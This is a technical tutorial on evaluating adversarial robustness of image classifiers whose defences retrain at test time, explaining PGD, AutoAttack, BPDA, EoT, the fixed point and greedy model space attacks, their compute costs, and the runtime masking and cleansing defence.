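# Adaptive attacks on defences that train or retrain: when the attacker must re-run the training, and what robustness evaluations then cost

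## Why the order of training and attack matters

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers have studied the problem mostly on image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can cause a wrong answer. With most defences, the developer trains the model and freezes its parameters before putting it to use. Some defences, however, continue training after the attacker's inputs arrive, often on those inputs. Their robustness is harder to judge because the model that makes the predictions differs from the one an evaluator can inspect beforehand.

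### Models that stay fixed

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. An attacker starts with a photograph that a classifier correctly labels "dog", may change each number by at most 8, and succeeds if the classifier gives the changed photograph any other label. The limit of 8 is the perturbation budget, epsilon (ε). Pixel values are usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1 in papers, so the budget appears there as 8/255. For a classifier f and an image x with true label y, a changed image x′ is an adversarial example if no value in x′ differs from its counterpart in x by more than ε, and f(x′) ≠ y. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that this kind of limit matches real threats poorly, but they keep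 it because it makes a claim of robustness precise enough to refute.

If the attacker alters 1,000 test photographs this way and the classifier still labels 530 of them correctly, its robust accuracy against that attack is 53%. Its clean accuracy, measured on the original photographs, might be 87%.

Attackers do not guess at the changes. A classifier has a loss function L, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and calculus gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to increase it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

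x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇L) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, α is a small step size, and Π pulls any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a defence around the same procedure. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

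min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The developer runs PGD on each batch of training images to approximate the inner maximum, then updates θ on the attacked images. The resulting CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under PGD, and later attacks have not lowered that figure much.

In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts inputs against one model and uses them on another. This often works even when the two models differ in architecture and training data. AutoAttack is a ready-made set of four attacks introduced by Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, another gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more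 than 50 published classifiers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. They proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack has since become the standard test for fixed models, whose parameters no longer change once the attacker acts. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard, keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and has 93.6% clean accuracy. The best undefended classifiers reach 99.5% on clean images. A new defence could therefore do much better, but a claimed jump of twenty points deserves some suspicion.

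### What the broken defences taught

A successful attack on a photograph shows that a change within the budget makes the classifier get it wrong. A failed attack doesn't rule out such a change, because the attack can't try every possibility. With whole-number pixel values, each of the photograph's 3,072 numbers has up to 17 options, so an attack is a search that may miss an adversarial example. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower the measured figure. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, and no useful proof is available for most large networks.

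*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how far the bound can be from the true robustness. It examined the nine defences at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against a fully informed attacker without offering proofs. Seven appeared robust because their gradients were obfuscated, meaning missing, random or numerically useless, so PGD failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and they could not invalidate its claims.

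Two of their techniques recur in nearly every later evaluation. The first, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), attacks defences that contain a step with no usable gradient. Suppose a defence cleans the image with a procedure g and then classifies the result with f, so that the prediction is f(g(x)). The attacker runs the real g to compute the prediction, but replaces it with a similar differentiable function to compute the gradient. Since a cleaning step returns something close to its input, the replacement can be the identity, and the attacker then uses the gradient of f at g(x) as the gradient of the whole system. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but it is accurate enough for an attack that takes many steps. The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a defence that cleaned images with a generative model. It dismissed an attack through the whole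 system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required, but BPDA reduced the accuracy to 9%.

Expectation over Transformation (EoT) deals with randomness. If the defence applies a random transformation t before classifying, a gradient computed for one draw of t may be useless for the next. The attacker averages over several draws:

∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ f(tᵢ(x))

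Expectation over Transformation (EoT) averages the attack's gradients over random draws of a defence's randomness. With ten draws per step, it reduced the accuracy of a defence that randomly switched off neurons to zero, at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Another ICLR defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its authors had set aside a stronger attack, over more choices of randomness, as "computationally impossible". That attack, carried out with EoT, reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

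Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack down does not make a defence more robust, which matters a great deal for defences that retrain. If two defences are otherwise equally robust, but finding adversarial examples takes one second against the first and ten seconds against the second, the second is no more robust. They consider it meaningless to cap the attacker's computing power artificially.

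Researchers had been advised to test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. They soon began doing so, but this did not make their evaluations reliable. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that researchers tried adaptive attacks on almost none of their proposed defences in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they selected from leading conferences, using no new techniques. The original evaluations usually failed because researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single attack beat all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated.

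Checklists do not solve this problem. The 2018 study listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a one-step attack doing better than a many-step one, and later authors began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence does not obfuscate gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the signs do not cover every case, so passing the test is not conclusive.

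Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly advise attacking the full defence, or something close to it, with all its components included. For a fixed model, these components include the cleaning steps and the random draws. If the defence trains at test time, they also include the training.

### Three orders of events

Everything so far assumes that training ends before the attacker acts. The attacker, or an evaluator playing that role, searches for adversarial examples against the finished model and submits them to the same model. The final model is therefore the right target, and the search results reflect how the deployed system behaves, except that a weak search may miss adversarial examples.

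A defender may instead train after the attacker has acted, using the attacker's inputs. The attacker takes the current model, F, and alters the dog photograph until F classifies it as "airplane". The defender receives the altered photograph, unlabelled and usually together with others, and updates the model on them before predicting. The updated model, F*, may well classify the photograph as "dog". Fooling F therefore doesn't show that the attack beats the defence, which predicts with F*.

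The target of the attack is the procedure that turns inputs into models, because each candidate input leads to its own model. Suppose the evaluator waits for the defender to produce F* and then runs AutoAttack on it. The search would probably find a new altered photograph that fools F*. In deployment, however, the defender would never use F* on that photograph, because the defender would first train on it and get another model. Neither the model before the update nor any one model after it can therefore serve as the target.

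The error can be large enough to make a nearly useless defence look highly robust. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested a defence that updates the model for each incoming image. One of its CIFAR-10 experiments used 1,000 test images and started from an ordinary undefended network, which AutoAttack reduced to 0% accuracy. The updating defence scored 94.2% on the same kind of attacked images, which were aimed at the model before it updated. That was slightly higher than its 93.1% on clean images. When the attack re-ran the defence's updates during the search, accuracy fell to 8.0%.

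*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) points out that the RobustBench leaderboard excludes models that optimise anything during inference, and that AutoAttack was not designed for them.

In the remaining order, the attacker supplies some of the data before training begins, for instance by planting images where a developer will collect them, so the finished model depends partly on the attack. An evaluator can still run AutoAttack on that model to learn how it copes with altered test images. But the result holds only for that one set of planted data, because different planted data would have led to a different model. The usual definitions exclude this attacker. Carlini and colleagues list planting a hidden weakness in the model among the things that defences against adversarial examples do not address.

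### The appeal of moving last

Ian Goodfellow made the best-known early case for training after the attack, despite the trouble it causes, arguing that a fixed model is a "sitting duck". *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) starts with an attack that uses no altered images. The attacker submits ordinary test photographs until the model makes a mistake, then submits that photograph again and again. If the model errs on a share r of natural inputs, the first mistake takes about 1/r attempts. With an error rate of 2% and 10,000 submissions, the attacker finds a mistake after about 50 attempts, the remaining 9,950 are all errors, and the overall error rate is about 99.5%.

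Better training barely helps, because the same model would need a natural error rate of roughly one in 10,000 to hold its error rate under this attack to 5%. Adversarial training does not lower the natural error rate and often raises it. Randomising the answers does not protect a fixed model either. Once the attacker finds an input that the model gets wrong more often than right, repeating that input produces errors more than half the time.

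Goodfellow describes a trivial changing model that does better. It memorises every input it has seen and gives no answer when one is repeated, so the attacker can no longer exploit a mistake by repeating it, and the error rate falls back to r or below. The model has obvious drawbacks, since two honest users may send the same e-mail to a spam filter, but he offers it as a toy example to show that a changing model can reach a level of security that no fixed model can.

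He also acknowledged that the defence fails against an attacker who holds a full copy of the model. Such an attacker can search offline, collect 10,000 *different* mistakes, and submit each of them once, for an error rate of 100%. He hoped for a "white fading to black box" setting, in which the attacker knows everything about the model at one moment, but its updates are so unpredictable that this knowledge soon becomes outdated. He had no defence that achieved this, and he doubted that changing the model would be enough without other measures, such as declining doubtful inputs or limiting the number of queries. He also noted that developers freeze models because training updates are unreliable and can ruin a model that worked.

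Goodfellow was writing about repeated and otherwise correlated inputs. Later researchers applied the idea to small perturbations, where moving last has a more direct advantage. The defender already has the altered images, the attacker can no longer revise them, and perhaps the defender can learn from the batch itself how they were altered. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) express this hope in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, and add a practical reason: many deployed systems already predict in large batches, so the defender has a whole batch of unlabelled inputs to train on. A defence that does this is called a transductive defence, after the older term for learning that uses the unlabelled test inputs.

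### The one-round game

Whether the hope is justified depends on who knows what, and when. Chen and colleagues fix this in a game with one round:

1. Nature supplies a labelled training set D and a test set V, drawn from the same distribution. The defender may train a base model F on D.
2. The attacker receives V with its correct labels, and also knows D, F and the defender's adaptation procedure, written Γ. The attacker alters each test image within the budget, which gives V′, and sends the images without their labels, U′, to the defender.
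3. The defender runs the adaptation procedure and obtains a new model, F* = Γ(F, D, U′).
4. A referee scores F* on the altered images against the true labels.

The attacker has the labels and the clean images, and controls the whole batch. The defender sees neither the labels nor the clean images, so Γ cannot train on the right answers, but the defender moves last. Without Γ, the referee scores F itself, so the older test of a fixed model is a special case of this game. With Γ, the defender trains on U′, and the referee then tests the trained model on U′ too. The attacker therefore has to solve a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose objective contains the result of another optimisation.

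Chen and colleagues call an attack adaptive only if it explicitly uses Γ. Running AutoAttack on F and submitting the results to F* is therefore not adaptive, however strong the attack is against F. They also extend the game to several rounds, for defenders who carry an updated model over from one batch to the next. In that setting, it matters whether the attacker can see the intermediate models.

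Even in a single round, the attacker cannot see the defender's private randomness, meaning the random choices made in training after the attacker has moved. Examples are the initial weights of a network and the points from which PGD starts during adversarial training. Security has a long-established rule that a defence must not depend on keeping its method secret, but Carlini and colleagues allow a secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Randomness drawn fresh for each use qualifies as long as the attacker knows the distribution it comes from. The timing of the draw matters in randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. An attacker can easily find an input that defeats a small number of noise samples fixed in advance, but if the defender draws the samples after the attacker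 has chosen the input, that input has to work against noise the attacker has never seen.

The kind of robustness a transductive defence can claim also depends on whether Γ uses private randomness. If Γ makes no random choices, an attacker who knows Γ, F and D can compute exactly which model any candidate batch will lead to. Moving last then hides nothing from the attacker, and any remaining protection comes from the difficulty of the search and the computation it requires. The history of PixelDefend and other defences of its time gives little reason to trust such protection. If Γ draws fresh randomness, the attacker can still run it, but gets only a sample from the models that the defender might end up with. The natural response is to average over samples, as in EoT. Each sample took one pass through a network in the 2018 attacks, but takes a complete training run against a defender who retrains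 from scratch.

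## How an attacker puts the defender's training inside the attack

An attacker who knows the adaptation procedure Γ can run it on any candidate batch of altered images and test the resulting model. One run shows how well that batch works but not how to improve it, and a batch of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs has about 31 million pixel values to set. Chen and colleagues proposed two attacks, the fixed point attack (FPA) and the greedy model space attack (GMSA), that run Γ repeatedly and use the resulting models to guide the search for a better batch.

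### The bilevel problem

With V′ for the altered test set and U′ for the same images without their labels, the attacker wants to solve

max over V′ of L_a(F*, V′), where F* is the model that minimises L_d(F, D, U′)

The attacker's loss L_a grows as F* does worse on the altered images. The defender's training loss L_d depends on the labelled training set D and the altered images. The outer problem is choosing the images, and the inner problem is the defender's training.

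The referee in the one-round game counts mistakes, but that count usually stays the same when a pixel's value changes slightly, so it has no useful gradient. Chen and colleagues instead mostly set L_a to cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

PGD needs the gradient of L_a with respect to each pixel value x. If θ* stands for the parameters of F*, the chain rule splits that gradient in two:

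dL_a/dx = ∂L_a/∂x + (∂L_a/∂θ) · (dθ*/dx)

The first term is the pixel's effect on the loss when the model stays fixed, which ordinary PGD computes. The second term is the pixel's effect on the loss through the defender's training, which is absent when the model is fixed.

The factor dθ*/dx is how much each trained parameter would shift if one pixel of one test image changed. Chen and colleagues describe Γ as far from differentiable and see no good substitute for it. BPDA can replace a cleaning step with the identity, but Γ takes images and returns a network, so it has no such obvious substitute. Chen and colleagues also considered neural tangent kernels, which approximate network training with simpler mathematics, but found no version that covers training on unlabelled data. Tramèr and colleagues likewise warn against treating BPDA as a general-purpose method for handling non-differentiable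 functions.

The derivative through training often exists, because nearly any learning algorithm is a long sequence of differentiable operations. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) uses this to compute exact gradients through entire training runs. For standard training routines, however, those gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimisation. Training is therefore more accurately described as "not usefully differentiable" than as "not differentiable".

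The attack is also harder because the defence trains its model on the attack images, so every change to them changes the model the attacker has to fool. The images in a batch affect one another too, since each one helps train the model that classifies the others.

Finally, Γ may use private randomness, in which case a batch leads to a distribution of models. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem with a defence that retrains a network from scratch on each batch of MNIST handwritten digits. On one attack batch, accuracy was 10.97% in the attacker's own simulation but 79.37% when the defender trained on the same batch with different random choices. They attribute the gap to the batch not fooling the wider range of models the defence can produce, since some of the attacker's earlier simulated models still reached 71.28% on it. Selection probably widened the gap. The attacker submits whichever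 of ten batches did best in simulation, which favours lucky draws, and the defender's accuracy varied little over five runs with different random seeds. An evaluator should therefore take the final score from a fresh run of Γ, not from the simulation that selected the batch.

### The fixed point attack

FPA drops the second term of the gradient and tries to make up for it by running Γ again and again:

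1. Start from a model F₀, normally the one that the defender trained before the attack.
2. Run PGD against the latest model, Fᵢ, to get an altered batch Uᵢ.
3. Run Γ on Uᵢ to get the next model, Fᵢ₊₁.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for i = 0, 1, …, T.
5. Score each batch Uᵢ on the model it produced, Fᵢ₊₁, and submit the batch with the highest loss.

Chen and colleagues adapted the method from work by Lorraine and Duvenaud on tuning the settings of supervised training. The name refers to a batch U* that the process would ideally settle on, one that PGD would find again when run against Γ(U*). Such a batch would be the best attack on the model it produces. With T = 0, the attacker targets only F₀, and FPA becomes the ordinary transfer attack.

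The process is not guaranteed to converge. U₁ fools F₁, but the defender will train on U₁ and use F₂, which PGD did not attack. In experiments on two defences that retrain from scratch, Chen and colleagues found that the FPA batches usually did not get stronger from one round to the next. FPA is still worth running because it broke at least one published defence.

### Attacking a set of models

GMSA differs from FPA only in step 2. The attacker keeps every model from the earlier rounds and runs PGD against all of them at once. In round i there are i + 1 such models, F₀ to Fᵢ, and Chen and colleagues combine their losses in two ways:

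AVG: L(V′) = (1/(i+1)) · Σⱼ L_a(Fⱼ, V′)

MIN: L(V′) = minⱼ L_a(Fⱼ, V′)

With AVG, the attacker looks for images that give the models a high average loss, so a very high loss on one model can make up for a low loss on another. With MIN, only the lowest loss counts, so the attacker has to raise the loss on whichever model the images currently affect least.

Both losses approximate a modified version of the attacker's problem:

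max over U′ of [ min over Ū near U′ of L_a(Γ(Ū), U′) ]

Here the defender trains on some batch Ū similar to U′, and the attacker wants images that do damage even when Ū is the batch least favourable to the attack. Chen and colleagues call the set of models that training on these batches can produce a model space. They conclude that an effective attack on a transductive defence may need to target such a space.

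In the modified problem, the attack set and the training input no longer have to be the same batch, although the extra layer of optimisation makes the problem look harder. The attacker can train models on a few batches, freeze them, and search for images with ordinary PGD, which needs only the first term of the gradient.

A good solution to the modified problem also solves the original one. The batches near U′ include U′ itself, so the inner minimum cannot be larger than L_a(Γ(U′), U′), the loss that the attacker wants to raise. But some batch might fool only the model trained on it, and the modified objective would give that batch a low value. Chen and colleagues accept that such "brittle" batches may exist, but argue that they would be hard to find. Robust accuracy under GMSA is an upper bound because PGD may miss successful attacks and the objective itself may exclude some.

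GMSA also follows the modified objective only loosely. It uses the few batches produced in earlier rounds instead of all nearby batches. These are fairly similar to one another, because each lies within ε of the clean images, so any two differ by at most 2ε per pixel value. But the set of models includes the base model F₀, which may never have trained on any altered batch, and lacks the model that U′ itself will lead to, so the guarantee in the previous paragraph no longer applies. Step 5 partly repairs this by running Γ on each batch and scoring the batch on the resulting model. The final choice therefore uses the original problem rather than the relaxed one used in the search, though with the attacker's randomness in place of the defender's.

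The approach relies on adversarial images transferring between models, which they often do even when the networks are quite different. The models in GMSA share an architecture, a labelled training set and a training procedure, and differ only in the altered batch and the random choices, so images that fool all the earlier models have a good chance of fooling the next one. This is an empirical expectation, though, and it can fail for some defences. If fresh random choices give each trained model different weaknesses, images that fool ten simulated models may not fool the eleventh. Chen and colleagues found some sign of this in a defence that repeats adversarial training on every batch.

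### A small example

Suppose the batch is one photograph of a dog and the attacker has only three altered versions to choose from, A, B and C. Γ has no randomness, and a model misclassifies a version if its loss on it is above 0.5. The losses are invented:

| Model | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model F₀ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Model trained on A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Model trained on B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
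| Model trained on C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Training on A or B makes the model handle that one but leaves it open to the other. Training on C hardly helps.

FPA begins with the base model, where A has the highest loss. Γ trains on A, and the loss on A falls to 0.1. B is now the best attack, so Γ trains on B, and its loss also falls to 0.1. A is then the best attack again, and FPA keeps alternating between the two. Each version has a loss of only 0.1 on the model trained on it, so the defence classifies the photograph correctly whether the attacker submits A or B. An evaluator who relied on FPA would report 100% robust accuracy, although C fools every model in the table.

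GMSA also chooses A in round 0. In round 1 the attacker targets both the base model and the model trained on A. The average losses are 0.5 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.7 for C, and the minimum losses are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7, so both variants choose B. In round 2 the attacker targets three models. The averages are 0.63, 0.60 and 0.70, and the minimums are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, so both variants choose C. Γ trains on C, but the loss falls only to 0.6, so the attack succeeds.

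The two variants would choose differently if the loss on C were 0.62 on the first three models. MIN would still choose C in round 2, but AVG would return to A (0.63 against 0.62 for C), choose B in round 3, and reach C only in round 4, after two more training runs. MIN has a drawback that the table doesn't show, however. With millions of pixel values to adjust, the model with the lowest loss keeps changing during the search, and Chen and colleagues found that PGD needs more steps to make progress.

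Neither variant was consistently better in the experiments. On MNIST, the same defence scored 79.37% against GMSA-AVG but only 6.17% against GMSA-MIN. Against repeated adversarial training, however, GMSA-AVG was the stronger attack. An evaluator should run both and report the lower accuracy.

GMSA succeeded because at least one allowed change, C, still worked after the defender had trained on it. If every allowed change lost its effect after such training, GMSA would fail too, and the defence would really be robust.

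### What the attack costs

The estimate below is calculated from Chen and colleagues' published settings, not measured. It counts gradient passes, each of which runs one image forward through one network and the gradient back. It assumes that all the networks are the same size, that PGD runs once per image without restarts, and that the whole test set of 10,000 images forms one batch. It leaves out the small amount of computation needed to score the batches.

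Chen and colleagues usually set T = 9. Since i runs from 0 to 9, the loop has ten rounds and runs Γ ten times. Let S be the number of PGD steps. FPA attacks one model per round, which takes 10S passes per image. GMSA-AVG attacks one model in the first round, two in the second and ten in the last, and every PGD step needs a gradient from each of them:

S · (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 55S

For GMSA-MIN, Chen and colleagues multiply the number of steps in round i by i + 1. At each step, the image goes forward through all i + 1 models to find the one with the lowest loss, but Chen and colleagues send the gradient back through that one only. The number of backward passes is again 55S. The number of forward passes is larger:

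S · (1² + 2² + … + 10²) = 385S

Of these, 55S are part of full gradient passes and 330S are forward only. Sending gradients back through every model at every step would require 385S full gradient passes.

| Attack (10,000 images, S = 100) | Gradient passes | Extra forward passes | Training runs inside the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on a fixed model | 1 million | none | 0 |
| FPA | 10 million | none | 10 |
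| GMSA-AVG | 55 million | none | 10 |
| GMSA-MIN | 55 million | 330 million | 10 |

The search in GMSA-MIN takes about three times as much computation as the search in GMSA-AVG, assuming the common rule of thumb that a backward pass takes about twice as much as a forward pass.

The training comes on top. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so ten ordinary training runs of 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set) take

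10 · 100 · 50,000 = 50 million passes

This counts only the labelled images, and a defence that also trains on the unlabelled batch needs more. Attacking such a defence with GMSA-AVG takes at least 105 million passes in total, about a hundred times as many as plain PGD takes against a fixed model.

Adversarial training takes more computation because it runs PGD on training images. For the defence that repeats adversarial training, Chen and colleagues trained for 110 epochs with ten PGD steps, on batches of half clean and half adversarial images. Ten such runs make 55 million visits to training images. If half of the images in each batch are adversarial, a visit takes six passes on average, because every second image needs ten PGD passes and every image needs one pass to update the model. The total is then 330 million passes. If every image instead appears in both a clean and an adversarial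 copy, a visit takes twelve passes and the total is 660 million. GMSA-AVG then takes roughly 385 to 715 million passes, most of them for the defender's own training.

Adding rounds increases the search more than the training. The search in GMSA-AVG takes S(T+1)(T+2)/2 passes per image, so going from ten rounds (T = 9) to twenty (T = 19) doubles the training but raises the search from 55S to 210S passes. Restarts also multiply the search. In one set of experiments, Chen and colleagues ran PGD 14 times per image in every round, with different losses and starting points, and reduced T to 2. With S = 100, GMSA-AVG then takes 14 · (1 + 2 + 3) · 100 = 8,400 passes per image, compared with 5,500 for one PGD run per round with T = 9.

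The count of passes leaves out some requirements. Extra machines can speed up a training run, but the rounds must still run one after another because each needs the model from the round before. Memory is also limited. Chen and colleagues computed the gradients one model at a time and added them up, since ten networks might not fit on their graphics cards together. An evaluator also needs at least one more training run, with fresh randomness, to represent the defender. Five such runs increase the total training by half.

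Ten runs of Γ cover the entire test set if the defender trains on it as one batch, but if the defender adapts to each image separately, the attacker needs ten runs per image, or 100,000 in total. Although each run may be short, Chen and colleagues cut their tests of such defences to 1,000 images.

### Alternatives to re-running the training

The alternative that needs the least compute is a transfer attack from the initial model, which involves no training. Evaluators can weaken it by accident, because AutoAttack by default returns the original photograph when it fails to fool the model or when the model already gets the photograph wrong. If the initial model is fairly robust, most of the images are therefore unchanged. Croce and colleagues tested this on a defence that adds a layer with iterative computation to a robust classifier. Transferred AutoAttack images left it with 60.9% accuracy.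 When they instead transferred images from a version of PGD that keeps raising the loss, including images that had failed to fool the initial model, accuracy fell to 52.2%. The classifier without the defence had 53.9%, so the apparent gain came entirely from the weaker attack.

An attacker can also craft the attack against a shorter copy of the defence. Another defence in the same study changes the image in 20 gradient steps before classifying it. Croce and colleagues crafted images against a copy with 5 steps, using BPDA and averaging over four random starts, and tested them on the full version. Accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 65.9% for images transferred from the underlying classifier. With two other classifiers, the shorter copy lowered accuracy by 6 and 8 points more than transfer did. However, this defence doesn't change the model's parameters. A shorter copy may work less well against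 a defence that trains the model, because a network after five epochs may be a much poorer guide to the same network after 100 epochs.

Two other methods try to compute the second term of the gradient, the one that FPA and GMSA ignore. Unrolling treats the defender's training as one long formula and differentiates through it. Suppose the defender takes a single gradient step with learning rate η:

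θ₁ = θ₀ − η · ∂L_d/∂θ

The effect of a pixel x on the new parameters is then

dθ₁/dx = −η · ∂²L_d/∂θ∂x

Standard software can calculate this gradient, but the result becomes unreliable over many training steps. In a model with one parameter, each step multiplies the effect of earlier steps by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the training loss. If that factor stays at 0.9, 100 steps shrink an early effect to about 0.00003 of its size, and if it stays at 1.1, they enlarge it almost 14,000 times. Croce and colleagues warn of vanishing and exploding gradients for this reason. Some researchers therefore unroll only a few steps and accept an approximate gradient. This is reasonable against a defence that makes only a few updates, but against full retraining it leaves out most of the training's effect.

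Implicit gradients skip the steps and look only at the end of training. If θ* minimises the training loss, the gradient of L_d with respect to the parameters is zero there. When a pixel changes slightly, the minimum has to move so that the gradient is zero again, which gives

dθ*/dx = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L_d/∂θ∂x

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L_d with respect to the parameters. We can check the formula on a one-parameter model with the loss (θ − d)² + (θ − x)², where d is a training value and x is the attacker's value. The minimum θ* is halfway between d and x, so moving x by 1 should move θ* by 1/2. The formula gives the same result, since H = 4, the mixed derivative is −2, and −(1/4) · (−2) = 1/2.

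The formula doesn't depend on the number of training steps, which helps with long training runs. But a network with ten million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁴ entries, so attackers can only approximate its inverse. Engstrom and colleagues note that these methods are accurate when the training loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single minimum) but lose their guarantees on large neural networks. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum, so the formula fits badly, even in principle, when a defender stops after a handful of updates.

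Engstrom and colleagues developed REPLAY, an algorithm that unrolls an entire training run exactly. Plain differentiation stores every intermediate result, which takes terabytes even for a network trained on MNIST. REPLAY saves only some of the states and repeats stretches of training to recover the others. For n training steps and a chosen constant k, it runs the training 1 + log_k(n) times and stores on the order of k · log_k(n) states. With n = 10,000 and k = 10, one gradient takes five training runs and about 40 saved states.

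One gradient covers the whole batch, but an attack needs many gradients. By this count, a hundred PGD steps would take at least 500 training runs, compared with ten for GMSA. The true figure would be higher because differentiating through a backward pass takes two to three times the work of an ordinary one. REPLAY also requires the attacker to fix all the randomness in the training. If the defender's randomness is private, each gradient would apply to only one of the possible models, and averaging over several draws would multiply the compute again.

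The infinite gradients remain a problem even with exact computation. Engstrom and colleagues dealt with them by changing the training routine, for example using wider networks, replacing max pooling with average pooling, and scaling down the network's final output. They call the result "metasmooth" training. An evaluator could use their test for it, which takes three training runs: one on the original data, one with a small random change to the pixels of some training images, and one with twice that change. If the parameters move in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third, gradients through the training are likely to be useful.

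An attacker cannot choose the defender's training routine, but attacks designed on a smooth version may transfer to the ordinary one. Engstrom and colleagues tested this with data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts training data to damage the finished model. Under smooth training, changing 1,000 of the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images and their labels lowered accuracy on clean test images from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point. With the same 1,000 images in ordinary training, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

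That attacker had much more freedom than one facing a transductive defence, who cannot change the labels and must stay within 8/255 of the original photographs. Engstrom and colleagues did not test transductive defences, but their result shows that gradients through a full training run can find damaging inputs that methods using less compute miss. A defence that survives GMSA may therefore still fail against an attacker with enough compute for hundreds of training runs.

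## Runtime masking and cleansing: retraining for each test input

Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC) fine-tunes an image classifier for every image it has to label. It is the defence from the opening section whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.2% to 8.0% when the attack re-ran RMC's updates. Wu, Yuan and Wu (2020) introduced it in *Adversarial Robustness via Runtime Masking and Cleansing* as, to their knowledge, the first defence that adapts the model after deployment. They also designed attacks using knowledge of how RMC works, and one nearly defeated it.

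### From a test image to an updated model

Before deployment, the developer builds a store of labelled images, D′. It contains the original training images and altered copies of them, which the developer makes by running an attack such as PGD against the trained base model. Each altered copy keeps the correct label of its original. For CIFAR-10, D′ has 50,000 clean images and 200,000 altered ones. When a test image x arrives, the defender takes four steps:

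1. Run x through the network and read off its features, the list of numbers that a layer near the end produces. Find the K images in D′ whose features are closest to those of x. On CIFAR-10, K is 1,024.
2. Set aside the closest 20% of these neighbours as a validation set and fine-tune the network on the rest, with their correct labels, until the validation loss stops falling.
3. Predict the label of x with the fine-tuned network.
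4. Train the network a little more on ordinary clean training images, which Wu and colleagues call calibration, and keep the result as the starting point for the next test image.

Step 4 makes RMC a stateful defence, so each prediction depends on earlier inputs. Wu and colleagues wanted the model to keep learning from the stream of test data, so they chose not to restore the original network after each image. Calibration is meant to stop the model from drifting towards the neighbourhood it trained on last.

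The test image determines which labelled neighbours the network trains on, but the network doesn't train on the test image itself because it has no label. A small enough change to a pixel leaves the list of neighbours unchanged, so the gradient through the defender's training, the term that FPA and GMSA ignore, is zero almost everywhere. When the list does change, the training changes abruptly.

D′ includes altered copies because clean neighbours would mislead the network. Wu and colleagues give the example of an automobile that PGD has altered so that the network classifies it as a truck. Its nearest neighbours among the clean training images are mostly trucks, and fine-tuning on them would reinforce the mistake. D′ also contains altered images of other classes that look like trucks to the network but carry their correct labels. In this mixture the truck-like pattern is a poor guide to the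 label, so training should make the network rely on other parts of the image instead, which is the "cleansing" in the method's name.

"Masking" means that the network's gradients change before the attacker's image reaches it. Wu and colleagues describe RMC as a gradient masking method and acknowledge that attackers have broken many such methods by simulating the masking. They argue that RMC is harder to simulate because its masking keeps changing as new data arrive, and that cleansing would help even without masking.

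### The original results

On CIFAR-10, under PGD with a budget of 8/255, RMC reportedly raised an undefended network's accuracy from 6.7% to 87.5% and an adversarially trained network's from 44.3% to 80.7%. It also improved clean accuracy in both cases. In these tests, Wu and colleagues crafted the images against the base model as it stood after training and then submitted them to RMC, so the attacks on RMC were transfer attacks.

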